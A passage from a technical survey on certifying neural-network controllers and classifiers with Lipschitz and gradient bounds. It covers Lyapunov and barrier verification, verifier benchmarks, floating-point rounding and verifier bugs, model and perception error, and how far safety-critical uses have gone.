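and they require $H(x)\le-\omega(x)$ for a small positive function $\omega$ that the designer chooses. The guarantee is then weaker than convergence. Every trajectory from the level set ends up in a smaller level set that just contains the ball, and stays there. For their pendulum $\mu$ is 0.3, so the proof alone permits the pendulum to remain at least 17° from upright.

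Even without a disturbance, there are two reasons to leave out a small ball around the target. First, both $V$ and its rate of change are zero at the target, so a box that contains the target stays inconclusive however small it gets, as happened with $x-\tanh x\ge0$. Second, training is imprecise. Wei and colleagues subtract a constant from the network so that $V(0)=0$, but if the gradient there is not exactly zero, $V$ is still negative on one side of the target. They check positivity only outside a ball of radius $\eta$, which is between 0.05 and 0.5 in their experiments.

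If the system is undisturbed, a separate proof can cover the gap. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used the solver dReal to verify a controller that levitates an iron ball, then linearised the closed loop near the target and checked its eigenvalues. Their largest real part was −7.48. Because this is negative, all states close enough to the target converge to it.

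### Training the controller and the Lyapunov function

Wei and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function $V$ together as networks of 1-Lipschitz layers, each scaled to a chosen Lipschitz constant. The scale for $V$ is 1 in most of their systems. The scale for the controller is larger, at 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole.

Training starts from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard optimal controller for the linearised system. From a random start, training often failed on the larger systems. The loss then adds four penalties:

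- $V$ too small at a sampled state.
- $H+\omega$ too large at a sampled state outside the ball.
- $V$ too small on the boundary of the state space.
- Uneven values of $V$ along that boundary.

The last penalty enlarges the certified region. If $V$ has nearly the same value all along the boundary, a level set can fill most of the space before it reaches the boundary. Whenever no sampled state violates the conditions, the algorithm sets $c$ to the lowest value of $V$ at the sampled boundary points and keeps the networks with the largest region so far.

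For the pendulum, the resulting level set covered 72% of the state space, compared with 23% for LQR and 29% for an earlier neural method. For the cartpole, it covered 5.4%, compared with 0.2% for LQR. On a ring of linked units, coverage fell from 87% with two state variables to 0.85% with eight. Geometry alone makes such percentages shrink as the dimension grows, since the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight.

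### Three inequalities to prove

The verifier has to show that a function $\Phi$ is never negative, for three choices of $\Phi$:

| $\Phi(x)$ | Where | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| $V(x)$ | Outside the ball of radius $\eta$ | $V$ is positive |
| $c-V(x)$ | Inside the ball of radius $\mu$ | The level set contains the ball |
| $-H(x)-\omega(x)$ | In the level set, outside the ball of radius $\mu$ | $V$ falls |

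The inclusion check in the second row is unnecessary when $c\ge L_V\mu$, because $V$ cannot exceed $L_V\mu$ within distance $\mu$ of the target. This condition held for two of the six systems.

None of these inequalities covers the boundary of the state space. Since $c$ comes from sampled boundary points, $V$ could dip below $c$ between them, and a trajectory could leave the state space there. Another branch-and-bound run over the faces of the state space would rule this out. Lowering $c$ by $L_V$ times the largest distance from a boundary point to its nearest sample would also rule it out.

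The choice of $\omega$ also affects how quickly the quadrotor is guaranteed to converge. Here $\omega$ is a millionth of the distance to the target. $V$ is below 0.12 inside the level set and must fall by at least $1.2\times10^{-7}$ per second outside the ball. The proof therefore guarantees only that the quadrotor reaches the ball within about 12 days. In simulation, it settled in about two seconds on average.

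The branch-and-bound procedure can also report success with a lower bound slightly below zero, once it has determined the minimum of $\Phi$ to within $10^{-6}$. This doesn't matter for the pendulum, where $\omega$ is at least 0.006 outside the ball. For the cartpole, quadrotor and arm, $\omega$ is smaller than the tolerance near the ball, so $V$ could rise slightly there if a run ended this way. Wei and colleagues don't say which stopping rule ended each run. Accepting only lower bounds of zero or more would remove the problem.

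### Bounds on each box

For a box with centre $x$, half-widths $d_i$ and half-diagonal $r$, the method computes value, gradient and Hessian lower bounds on $\Phi$ and keeps the largest. The value and gradient bounds are the earlier box formulas with the extra terms subtracted instead of added. The Hessian bound differs from the earlier one because it takes the absolute value of every second derivative at the centre:

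$$\Phi(x)-\sum_i d_i\left|\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}d_id_j\left|\frac{\partial^2\Phi}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}(x)\right|-\tfrac16T\,r^2\sum_id_i$$

Here $T$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along any one coordinate. The constants for positivity and inclusion come directly from the derivative bounds for Lipschitz networks.

The decrease condition is harder because the controllers use ReLU and clip their commands, so $H$ has corners and can't be Taylor-expanded directly. Wei and colleagues instead expand $\nabla V$ and the physics separately around the centre, multiply the two expansions, and bound every remainder. For the controller, they use only its Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, which limits the change in its command to at most $L_\pi r$ within the box.

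### How many boxes the proof may need

Suppose the procedure must find the minimum of $\Phi$ to within $\delta$. With the value bound, the uncertainty on a box is $L_\Phi r$, so $r$ must shrink in proportion to $\delta$, and the number of boxes in $n$ dimensions grows as $(1/\delta)^n$. With the gradient bound, the uncertainty is $L_{\nabla\Phi}r^2$, so $r$ only has to shrink in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$, and the number of boxes grows as $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$. For $n=4$ and $\delta=0.001$, these factors are $10^{12}$ and $10^6$.

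With the constants included, the formulas give about 16 trillion boxes for the value bound and 76 million for the gradient bound, for a cube of side 1 and a tanh network with one hidden sandwich layer and Lipschitz constant 1. The Hessian bound does not improve the exponent, because taking absolute values of the second derivatives leaves an uncertainty that still shrinks with $r^2$.

These counts assume that the procedure splits every box down to the smallest size. In practice it drops a box as soon as the lower bound is zero or more, so small boxes are necessary only where $\Phi$ is nearly zero. At the tolerance of $10^{-6}$ used in the experiments, the gradient formula gives an upper limit of roughly 6 quadrillion boxes for the cartpole's positivity check, but the check took a third of a second. A larger excluded ball also saves work, because $V$ and its rate of decrease are both close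 to zero near the target.

The smaller exponent does not apply to the decrease check, which took by far the longest on the larger systems. The check's bound contains a term proportional to $L_\pi r$, so its uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to $r$, as with the value bound. Any saving there has to come from a smaller coefficient, which the method can get by using the actual gradient of $V$ at the centre of each box instead of a worst-case gradient for the whole region.

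### Results on six simulated systems

Wei and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal, which runs only on a CPU, and with α,β-CROWN, a GPU verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The table gives average times for the decrease check when $V$ has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units:

| System | State variables | Derivative bounds (GPU) | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
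| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 4.4 s | About 989 s; half the runs timed out |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | Invalid numbers | 3.8 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 s | Invalid numbers | About 107 s; three of four runs timed out |
| Cartpole | 4 | 13 s | Invalid numbers | Over 4 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 506 s | Invalid numbers | Over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Internal error | Over 12 hours |

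The new method was the only one to finish the decrease check on all six. Part of its advantage over dReal comes from the GPU. On a CPU, it took 89 seconds for the cartpole and almost two hours for the quadrotor, and it did not finish the arm within 12 hours. But dReal also slowed down sharply on deeper networks, which the difference in hardware doesn't explain. dReal's positivity check for the pendulum took 0.06 seconds with one hidden layer, 55 seconds with two, and over an hour with three. The new method took at most 0.05 seconds on the CPU for each.

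The disturbances in these tests were small. Wind could accelerate the quadrotor by at most 0.003 m/s², and the force on the arm's tip was at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams.

Halving the permitted slope of $V$ reduced the time for the arm's decrease check from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues caution that such gains can be misleading, because shrinking $V$ also shrinks the quantities being tested while the tolerance stays the same.

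α,β-CROWN did complete the positivity and inclusion checks. For positivity it took between 0.9 and 14 seconds with one hidden layer, which was 1.2 to 18 times as long as the new method. On the arm's inclusion check it was faster, at 0.46 seconds against 7.67. However, Wei and colleagues had given it an easier problem. They write that α,β-CROWN accepts only linear constraints, so they replaced the ball with the largest cube that fits inside it, and in eight dimensions that cube has only about 1.5% of the ball's volume. On the same cube their own method took 0.34 seconds.

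That replacement may not have been necessary. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state a condition that applies only inside a ball. The verifier checks that each state either lies outside the ball or satisfies the condition, and it computes the distance from the target like any other function.

### Bound propagation without a gradient-Lipschitz constant

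In discrete time, a Lyapunov proof, like a barrier proof, doesn't involve the gradient of the certificate. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used α,β-CROWN to verify that

$$V(\mathrm{next}(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for a fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Their $V$ adds the absolute value of a network's output to a weighted distance from the target, so it is positive by construction and needs no positivity check.

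They also stopped requiring $V$ to fall throughout a box. Instead, each state in the box must either satisfy the decrease condition and stay in the box at the next step, or have $V(x)\ge\rho$. The certified region is the part of the box where $V<\rho$, which can extend to the box's edges. For $\mathrm{next}(x)=0.9x$ and $V(x)=\|x\|^2$, this certifies an entire square, whereas the older approach certifies only the circle inside it.

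Yang and colleagues verified controllers that receive only sensor readings and use a second network to estimate the state. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* reports that they demonstrated the controllers in simulation and left disturbances to future work. It also quotes Sicun Gao, a co-creator of dReal who was not involved in the research, calling scalability "the key bottleneck".

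The 2026 tutorial gives a discrete-time condition for disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to the right-hand side above, a state with $V\le\rho$ leads to a next state with $V\le(1-\kappa)\rho+\nu$. A system that starts in the level set therefore still stays there as long as $\nu\le\kappa\rho$.

In continuous time, the stability condition again involves the gradient of the Lyapunov function, $\nabla V$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to bound this gradient in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Like Vertovec and colleagues' barrier verifier, the software propagates linear bounds through the chain rule, working on one box at a time. It bounds the slope of tanh directly, because combining separate bounds on tanh and on squaring gave much looser results.

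The proof covers the band of states where $V$ lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, which leaves out a small level set around the target instead of a ball. It also requires the system to move inwards wherever the outer level set meets the edge of the box, a check missing from Wei and colleagues' list. If the verifier finds a counterexample close to either end of the band, it narrows the band and continues. Boxes it has already proved stay proved because the band only shrinks.

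On six test cases with two state variables, the extended α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds. Verifying a cartpole took 76,443 seconds (about 21 hours). Verifying a planar quadrotor took 58 hours and covered only the band from $V=0.2$ to $V=0.20001$. This proves that the system never leaves the inner level set, because $V$ would have to rise for a trajectory to cross the band outward, and $V$ falls everywhere in the band. It doesn't prove that the system reaches the target.

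*Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids the constant in the same way as the ReLU barriers. Its $V$ is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and the method checks the network's linear pieces one by one. A follow-up, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), addresses deep ReLU networks.

### What the gradient bound adds

The clearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' own software, which they ran with and without the derivative-based bounds on the same networks and GPU:

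| Check, one hidden layer | Value bound only | With gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, decrease | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cartpole, positivity | Over 4 hours | 0.35 s |
| Cartpole, decrease | Over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Arm, inclusion | 5.0 hours | 7.7 s |
| Arm, decrease | Over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

With two state variables, the extra derivatives took more time to compute than they saved. With four or more, the positivity and decrease checks finished with the extra derivatives and timed out without them. The test does not separate the gradient's contribution from the Hessian's. $L_{\nabla V}$ also matters more to the decrease check than the test shows, because by the product rule even the value bound in that check depends on it.

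These results show that derivatives help a verifier built on Lipschitz constants, but not that every verifier needs such constants. α,β-CROWN proved positivity on all six systems in seconds without a gradient-Lipschitz constant. Its failures on the decrease condition are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues had already used it to verify that condition for a path-following vehicle and a cartpole. Wei and colleagues cite the discrete-time work but not Li and colleagues' extension of it, so they may have used a less suitable formulation.

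The published cartpole times of 13 seconds and 21 hours are not comparable either. By the papers' own figures, the region Li and colleagues certified has about 640 times the volume of Wei and colleagues' region. The carts also have different masses and force limits, and only Wei and colleagues allow for a disturbance.

Wei and colleagues make their networks easier to verify by restricting the layers. The bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable with respect to the weights, so its users can instead put them into the training loss, which leaves the choice of layers open. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, training this way produced a quadrotor model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

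There appears to be no independent comparison of the two approaches. A fair one would run both verifiers on the same networks, regions and excluded sets, and let each tool's developers choose its settings.

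## What must hold for a certificate to be true of the deployed system

Every certificate is a theorem about a mathematical model. In that model the network computes with real numbers, the Lipschitz constants are true upper bounds, the physical system obeys known equations, and the inputs stay inside a stated set. If a deployed system breaks one of these assumptions, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that system.

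### Rounding in the network

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. The usual format for neural networks, float32, keeps about seven significant digits, while float64 keeps about sixteen and float16 about three. Rounding can make a function lose even basic properties. For example, the activation SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, always increases with $x$ in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at an input three millionths larger.

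A network that rounds is not Lipschitz, because its output changes in small jumps. Two inputs on either side of a jump can in principle be arbitrarily close, so no finite $L_f$ bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding to find inputs that changed a classifier's answer despite lying inside the certified radius. Their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST, and up to 15% on a neural network.

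Certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant are usually conservative, perhaps by enough to cover floating-point rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this on three ReLU image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. A search near the decision boundaries found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

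Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In float32, the intermediate values become so large that rounding removes digits that carry the signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Anyone who supplies the weights can therefore cause false certificates that a real-number verifier can't detect.

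Murray's repair is to bound the rounding separately. Let $m$ be the exact margin over a rival class and $\hat m$ the margin the computer produces. Suppose they differ by at most $E_0$ at the certified input $x$ and by at most $E_\varepsilon$ anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Then for every such $x'$,

$$\hat m(x')\ \ge\ m(x')-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ m(x)-L_m\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat m(x)-E_0-L_m\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon ,$$

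where $L_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. The certificate holds for the rounded network if the last expression is positive. The method computes $E_0$ and $E_\varepsilon$ by adding up worst-case rounding errors layer by layer, after checking that no number can overflow. It can tighten them by running a float64 copy of the network on the same input and measuring the difference.

The table gives certified accuracy for five of Murray's networks in float32. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten letters and digits.

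| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which is 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture. In float16, the method did not certify any inputs.

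The same chain of inequalities works for a gradient bound. With $f$ as the violation measure, $\hat f$ its rounded version, $\hat g$ the computed gradient and $e$ a limit on the error in $\hat g$,

$$\hat f(x+\delta)\le \hat f(x)+E_0+(\|\hat g\|+e)\,\varepsilon+\tfrac12L_{\nabla f}\,\varepsilon^2+E_\varepsilon .$$

Murray's formulas for $E_0$ and $E_\varepsilon$ assume that computing the activation causes no rounding error. This is true of ReLU but not of tanh or sigmoid, so the analysis leaves out the smooth networks for which gradient bounds are most useful. Murray expects covering them to add one more error term.

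The bounds also assume standard rounding rules, which some hardware and software don't follow. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the precision or order of its additions, and behave differently depending on them. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The order matters because rounding can make the same numbers add up to different totals. To rule out such behavior, a certificate has to cover the arithmetic of the deployment machine, or every order of operations it might use.

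### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is also a program, with its own rounding and bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a widely cited certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged, but a bug made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58, but the researchers found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

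A second bug made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, whatever the radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true certified radius is zero.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepts the program only with a proof that every approved output meets a formal definition of robustness. Murray later tested this certifier. It calculates with exact fractions, so the false certificates came from rounding in the network.

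The Dafny program also replaces power iteration, which approaches a matrix norm from below, with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration multiplies the matrix by its transpose, then does the same to the result, and so on. Each step squares the norm. After $n$ steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's norm, and takes the $2^n$-th root. For a matrix with 512 rows, the result exceeds the true norm by at most 0.08% after twelve steps.

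Computing this with exact fractions was slow, taking tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network because it uses float64, with a proven allowance for rounding. Murray proved the method correct in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that ran the experiments is not itself verified.

Another approach is to verify the network's source code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activations to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong.

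The benchmark includes 108 problems about 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with two to four inputs and two layers of 4 to 24 units. Half of the claims are true, and these follow from the value bound. With $k$ inputs, the output inside a cube of half-width 0.1 can't exceed its value at the centre by more than $0.1\sqrt k$. A verifier given the Lipschitz constant therefore needs only one evaluation. The software verifiers had to work through the code, and each had 900 seconds of processor time per problem. CBMC solved 55, ESBMC 16 and Pinaka 14, and the other five tools solved none. ESBMC proved true claims only for networks with layers of four units.

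### Constants estimated from samples

Several methods in earlier sections, including DeepNNC for reachable sets, estimate a Lipschitz constant by sampling. Sampling can underestimate the constant, which makes the certificate too large.

Take the one-input function

$$f(x)=0.5x+0.01\tanh(1000(x-0.3))+c$$

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its slope is close to 0.5 almost everywhere but reaches 10.5 at $x=0.3$. With a hundred random samples, there is a 65% chance that every observed slope is below 1. Suppose a verifier then uses $L_f=1$, and $c$ is such that $f(0.29)=-0.01$. The value bound certifies that $f$ stays negative up to $x=0.3$, but $f(0.3)$ is actually 0.005. The true $L_{\nabla f}$ is about 7,700, and a sampled estimate would usually miss most of that as well.

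CLEVER is an estimation method designed to correct for missed peaks. It records the largest gradient norm in each of many random batches, fits a statistical distribution to these maxima, and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate. The fit can still fail if no batch contains a point from the steep region. *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) cites tests by Jordan and Dimakis in which CLEVER was inaccurate even on small networks.

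Zhou and colleagues compute a guaranteed upper bound on $L_f$ instead, by enclosing the gradient in intervals and rounding every interval outwards. For differentiable networks, and for nearly all ReLU networks, they prove that the bound can be made as close to the true constant as the user likes. They acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to large networks, but suggest using it to check faster estimates on small ones.

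Sampling can support a weaker, probabilistic claim. If $n$ independent random samples all satisfy a condition, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the fraction of inputs that violate it is at most about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For a million samples and 99.9% confidence, this is about 7 in a million. When a Lipschitz constant is estimated as the largest slope observed in the samples, the same formula bounds the fraction of the region with steeper slopes, but not how steep they are.

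The claim also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. An attacker can deliberately look for the 7 in a million. Even without an attacker, a controller that makes 100 decisions per second could encounter a violation about every 24 minutes if the states it visits resemble the samples.

Randomized smoothing gives a different kind of probabilistic guarantee. The only element of chance is the certifier's sample of noisy copies, which may be unrepresentative. The user can make this as unlikely as necessary by drawing more copies. If the sample is representative, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

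### Errors in the physical model

A closed-loop proof applies to the engineer's equations. Real systems differ from those equations because of factors such as friction, worn parts and unexpected loads. Wei and colleagues treat model error as a disturbance, so their Lyapunov condition covers any model error within the assumed bound $\epsilon(x)$.

The form of the error bound affects what one can prove. In the earlier example, where the model was $\dot x=-x$ and $V=\tfrac12x^2$, an error of up to 0.1 ruled out a proof of convergence to the target. If the error is instead at most $0.1|x|$, then $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-0.9x^2$, and the state converges to the target exactly. But if the real system is $\dot x=0.2x$, the error is $1.2|x|$ and the state moves away from the target. Checking the proof would not reveal this, because the proof assumes the error bound.

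The model error allowed in published experiments can be very small. Wei and colleagues allowed 0.003 m/s² for their quadrotor, which in the vertical direction would cover an error of about 0.03% in its assumed mass, or 0.3 grams for a one-kilogram drone. Their proof does not cover any model error, however small, in parts of the state that their matrix $G$ leaves out.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, apply the same idea to barrier functions. Suppose the model is $\dot x=F(x)+G(x)u$, where $G$ now determines the effect of the command $u$, with errors of at most $\Delta_F$ in $F$ and $\Delta_G$ in $G$. The condition becomes

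$$B(x,u)=\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(F(x)+G(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))-\|\nabla h(x)\|\,(\Delta_F+\Delta_G\|u\|)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

A steep barrier therefore needs more margin, because the same model error changes $h$ faster. Larger commands need more margin too.

The bounds $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$ are hard to justify. Lindemann and colleagues fitted part of a car model to data from the driving simulator CARLA and set both to 0.1. On a real car, engineers would have to measure the errors across all the speeds, loads and road surfaces the proof is supposed to cover, because a bound measured on dry tarmac may not hold on ice.

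The same allowance can include a bound on the controller's rounding error. If rounding changes the command by at most a known amount, it acts on the physical system as another small disturbance.

### Errors in what the controller perceives

The proofs so far assume that the controller knows the true state, but in practice it has to estimate the state from sensors. If the estimate $\hat x$ is within $\Delta_X$ of the truth, Lindemann and colleagues require

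$$B(\hat x,u)-C\,\Delta_X\ge0,$$

where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of $B$ with the command held fixed. Since $B$ contains $\nabla h$, this constant depends on $L_{\nabla h}$. A barrier whose gradient changes slowly therefore tolerates larger perception errors.

In the earlier covering-set example, the constant is 10 and the margin is 0.1, so the state estimate can be off by at most 0.01. Delay counts toward the same limit because the state moves between updates. If the state moves at a speed of up to 3, it can travel 0.01 in 1/300 of a second, so a digital controller would have to update its command at least 300 times per second even with perfect sensors.

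Lindemann and colleagues tested this in CARLA on a controller that keeps a car in its lane. A convolutional network estimated the car's distance from the intended path using dashboard images, and the controller received the exact speed and heading. They set $\Delta_X$ to 0.1 and chose the Lipschitz constants by hand, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not prove that the car was safe. In a separate test, the controller received the full state without using the camera, and one run on an unfamiliar course ended in a collision. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because they had not proved that the controller met its conditions.

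Their theorem also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. In thick fog, or with a covered lens, many positions produce nearly the same image. No network can recover the position from that image alone, and the smallest valid $\Delta_X$ may be as wide as the road. A sensor stuck on one value causes the same problem. Other sensors can help, but the proof then needs an error bound for the combined estimate, including when a sensor fails.

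### Norm balls and real changes to an image

A classifier's certificate usually covers a ball around one image. A ball is a suitable model for an attacker who makes tiny changes to the pixels, but weather and lighting change many pixels at once. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 10 of its 255 levels barely alters its appearance, but moves it a Euclidean distance of $(10/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx2.17$, about 15 times the smallest radius in the earlier CIFAR-10 results.

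Fog has a similar effect. A simple model mixes the image $x$ with a uniform grey image $c$, giving $x+t(c-x)$ for fog of strength $t$. If the pixels typically differ from the grey by a quarter of the brightness range, fog of strength 1% reaches that radius. A ball large enough to contain realistic fog would also contain many images that no camera would produce, including some that show a different object.

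Verifying the fog directly makes more sense. With $v=c-x$, the violation measure along the line is $\varphi(t)=f(x+tv)$. Its slope, $\nabla f(x+tv)\cdot v$, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{\nabla f}\|v\|^2$. The gradient bound therefore applies to $\varphi$, and branch and bound has to split only the variable $t$ instead of 3,072 colour values.

The resulting proof covers only that fog formula applied to that image. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and glare and dirt on the lens would each need a separate formula. Researchers have also proposed measuring image changes by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far brightness has to move across the image, but Zhou and colleagues describe the choice of a suitable measure as an open problem.

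### Hazards missing from the specification

Even with perfect sensors and an exact model, a proof rules out only the hazards in its specification. Sharifi and Fazlyab's quadrotor proof covers only two spherical obstacles over one second of flight. A barrier that keeps two aircraft apart doesn't prevent either from hitting the ground, and a Lyapunov function that guarantees a robot arm reaches its target doesn't guarantee that the arm avoids people on the way.

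Once someone has identified a hazard, adding it to the specification is usually straightforward in principle. For a barrier function, the new unsafe states become another region where $h$ must be negative. The engineer then has to retrain and verify again, and the certified set may shrink or disappear. But a Lipschitz bound can't identify hazards missing from the specification. Finding those requires people who know the system and its surroundings, as well as testing under realistic conditions.

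Formally verified software has the same limitation. Tobler and colleagues used Dafny to check their program against a definition of robustness for networks that compute with real numbers. The program met this specification even when it issued false certificates for Murray's altered networks.

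## Safety-critical uses and how far they have gone

No use of a gradient-Lipschitz bound in a safety-critical system appears to have gone beyond simulation or computer analysis. The table sorts the main areas by the strongest evidence available for each.

| Area | Furthest stage | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Simulation | Assumed in the most realistic test |
| Aircraft and drones | Simulation | Computed for simplified models |
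| Robot arms | Simulation | Computed for one model |
| Power grids | Computer analysis of a railway supply | Estimated |
| Medical diagnosis and devices | Named only as motivation | None found |
| Networks that replace physical models | Industrial case studies | None found |

There appear to be no hardware tests of a system certified this way, and no approved product that relies on such a certificate.

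### Driving

In the most realistic driving experiment, Lindemann and colleagues trained a barrier function to keep a car in its lane in the simulator CARLA. CARLA's own controller managed the speed, and the barrier function governed the steering. The state consisted of the speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the car's sideways distance from the intended path, and the angle between its heading and the path. The steering model treated the car as a bicycle with wheels 2.51 metres apart.

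The expert was a PID controller, a conventional design that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It received the exact state, and its demonstrations came from a left turn on one course. To mark the edge of the certified set, Lindemann and colleagues labelled 40% of the demonstrated states as unsafe, choosing those that were rarely among the 200 nearest neighbours of other states. Such states tend to lie on the outside of the data. They were not necessarily dangerous, but labelling them unsafe keeps the certified set inside the region that the expert visited.

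The barrier $h$ was a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. While driving, the controller applied the smallest steering command that satisfied the barrier condition, with allowances for model and sensor error.

The guarantee requires closely spaced samples, as does the covering-set proof for known physics. The allowance for sensor error also depends on $L_{\nabla h}$, which is unknown before training, so the theorem applies only if the hand-chosen constants turn out to be large enough.

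The published settings leave little room for this. Let $L_Y$ be the rate at which the sensor readings change with the state, and $L_q$ the rate at which the condition, including its allowances, changes with the readings. With an assumed sensor error of 0.1 and a required margin of 0.01, the theorem needs

$$L_q\,L_Y\,(\varepsilon+0.1)\le0.01,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the covering distance of the demonstrations. Even with unlimited demonstrations, $L_qL_Y$ can be at most 0.1. Near a demonstration, the condition may then change by at most 0.1 per metre of sideways movement.

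Bends in the road also reduce the 0.01 margin. The condition includes the slope of $h$ with respect to heading, multiplied by the rate at which the road turns, and the theorem subtracts any variation over time from the margin. The speed controller aimed for 20 km/h. At that speed, the road turns at 0.28 radians per second on a bend with a radius of 20 metres, for example, and at zero on a straight. To keep this variation below 0.01, the slope would have to be below 0.036 per radian, so turning the car would barely affect $h$.

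Lindemann and colleagues report no check that their trained networks meet these conditions, so they assumed the guarantee in their experiment. They repeat training until the network meets the conditions "satisfactorily", and caution that "satisfaction of all constraints may in practice not be possible".

They measured performance by comparing the car's largest distance from the path with the expert's, starting from the same state. They ran this comparison on the training course and on an unfamiliar one. The controller with exact state information collided once, on the unfamiliar course. The camera-based controller, which used an 18-layer network, did worse on the distance comparison. The paper reports the camera network's accuracy only on training data, so it gives no evidence that the error stayed below 0.1 on the unfamiliar course.

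Wei and colleagues computed bounds for a simpler vehicle that follows a path, but that was also a simulation. Neither approach appears to have been tested on a real car.

### Aircraft, drones and robot arms

Drones have some of the most complete proofs. The quadrotor results in earlier sections use computed bounds, but for mathematical models with only six state variables. Robey and colleagues did not verify the networks in their two-aircraft simulation. The automatic expert in that simulation was a controller based on a barrier function that earlier researchers had derived as a formula, so a simpler safeguard was available for this task from the start. The runs by human players are therefore a better test of what learning can add.

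Robey and colleagues also give a laboratory robot arm that must not injure researchers as a motivation, but they did not include one in their experiments. The evidence for robot arms comes from Wei and colleagues, who used a simulated arm and proved only stability.

No one appears to have tested a system with a gradient-Lipschitz certificate in flight or on a physical robot. Such a test would show whether the assumed limits on model and sensor error are realistic, though it could not replace the proof.

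### Medicine and power grids

This literature mentions medical diagnosis mainly as a reason to care about robustness. *AI Verification*, a guide published with software on GitHub, lists it with autonomous driving as a field where errors can have severe consequences. The guide's method limits only the output's Lipschitz constant, $L_f$. After each training step, it adjusts the weights so that the product of the layers' constants stays below a chosen limit. The guide describes no medical experiment. No study appears to bound how fast the gradient can change in a diagnostic network or a medical device.

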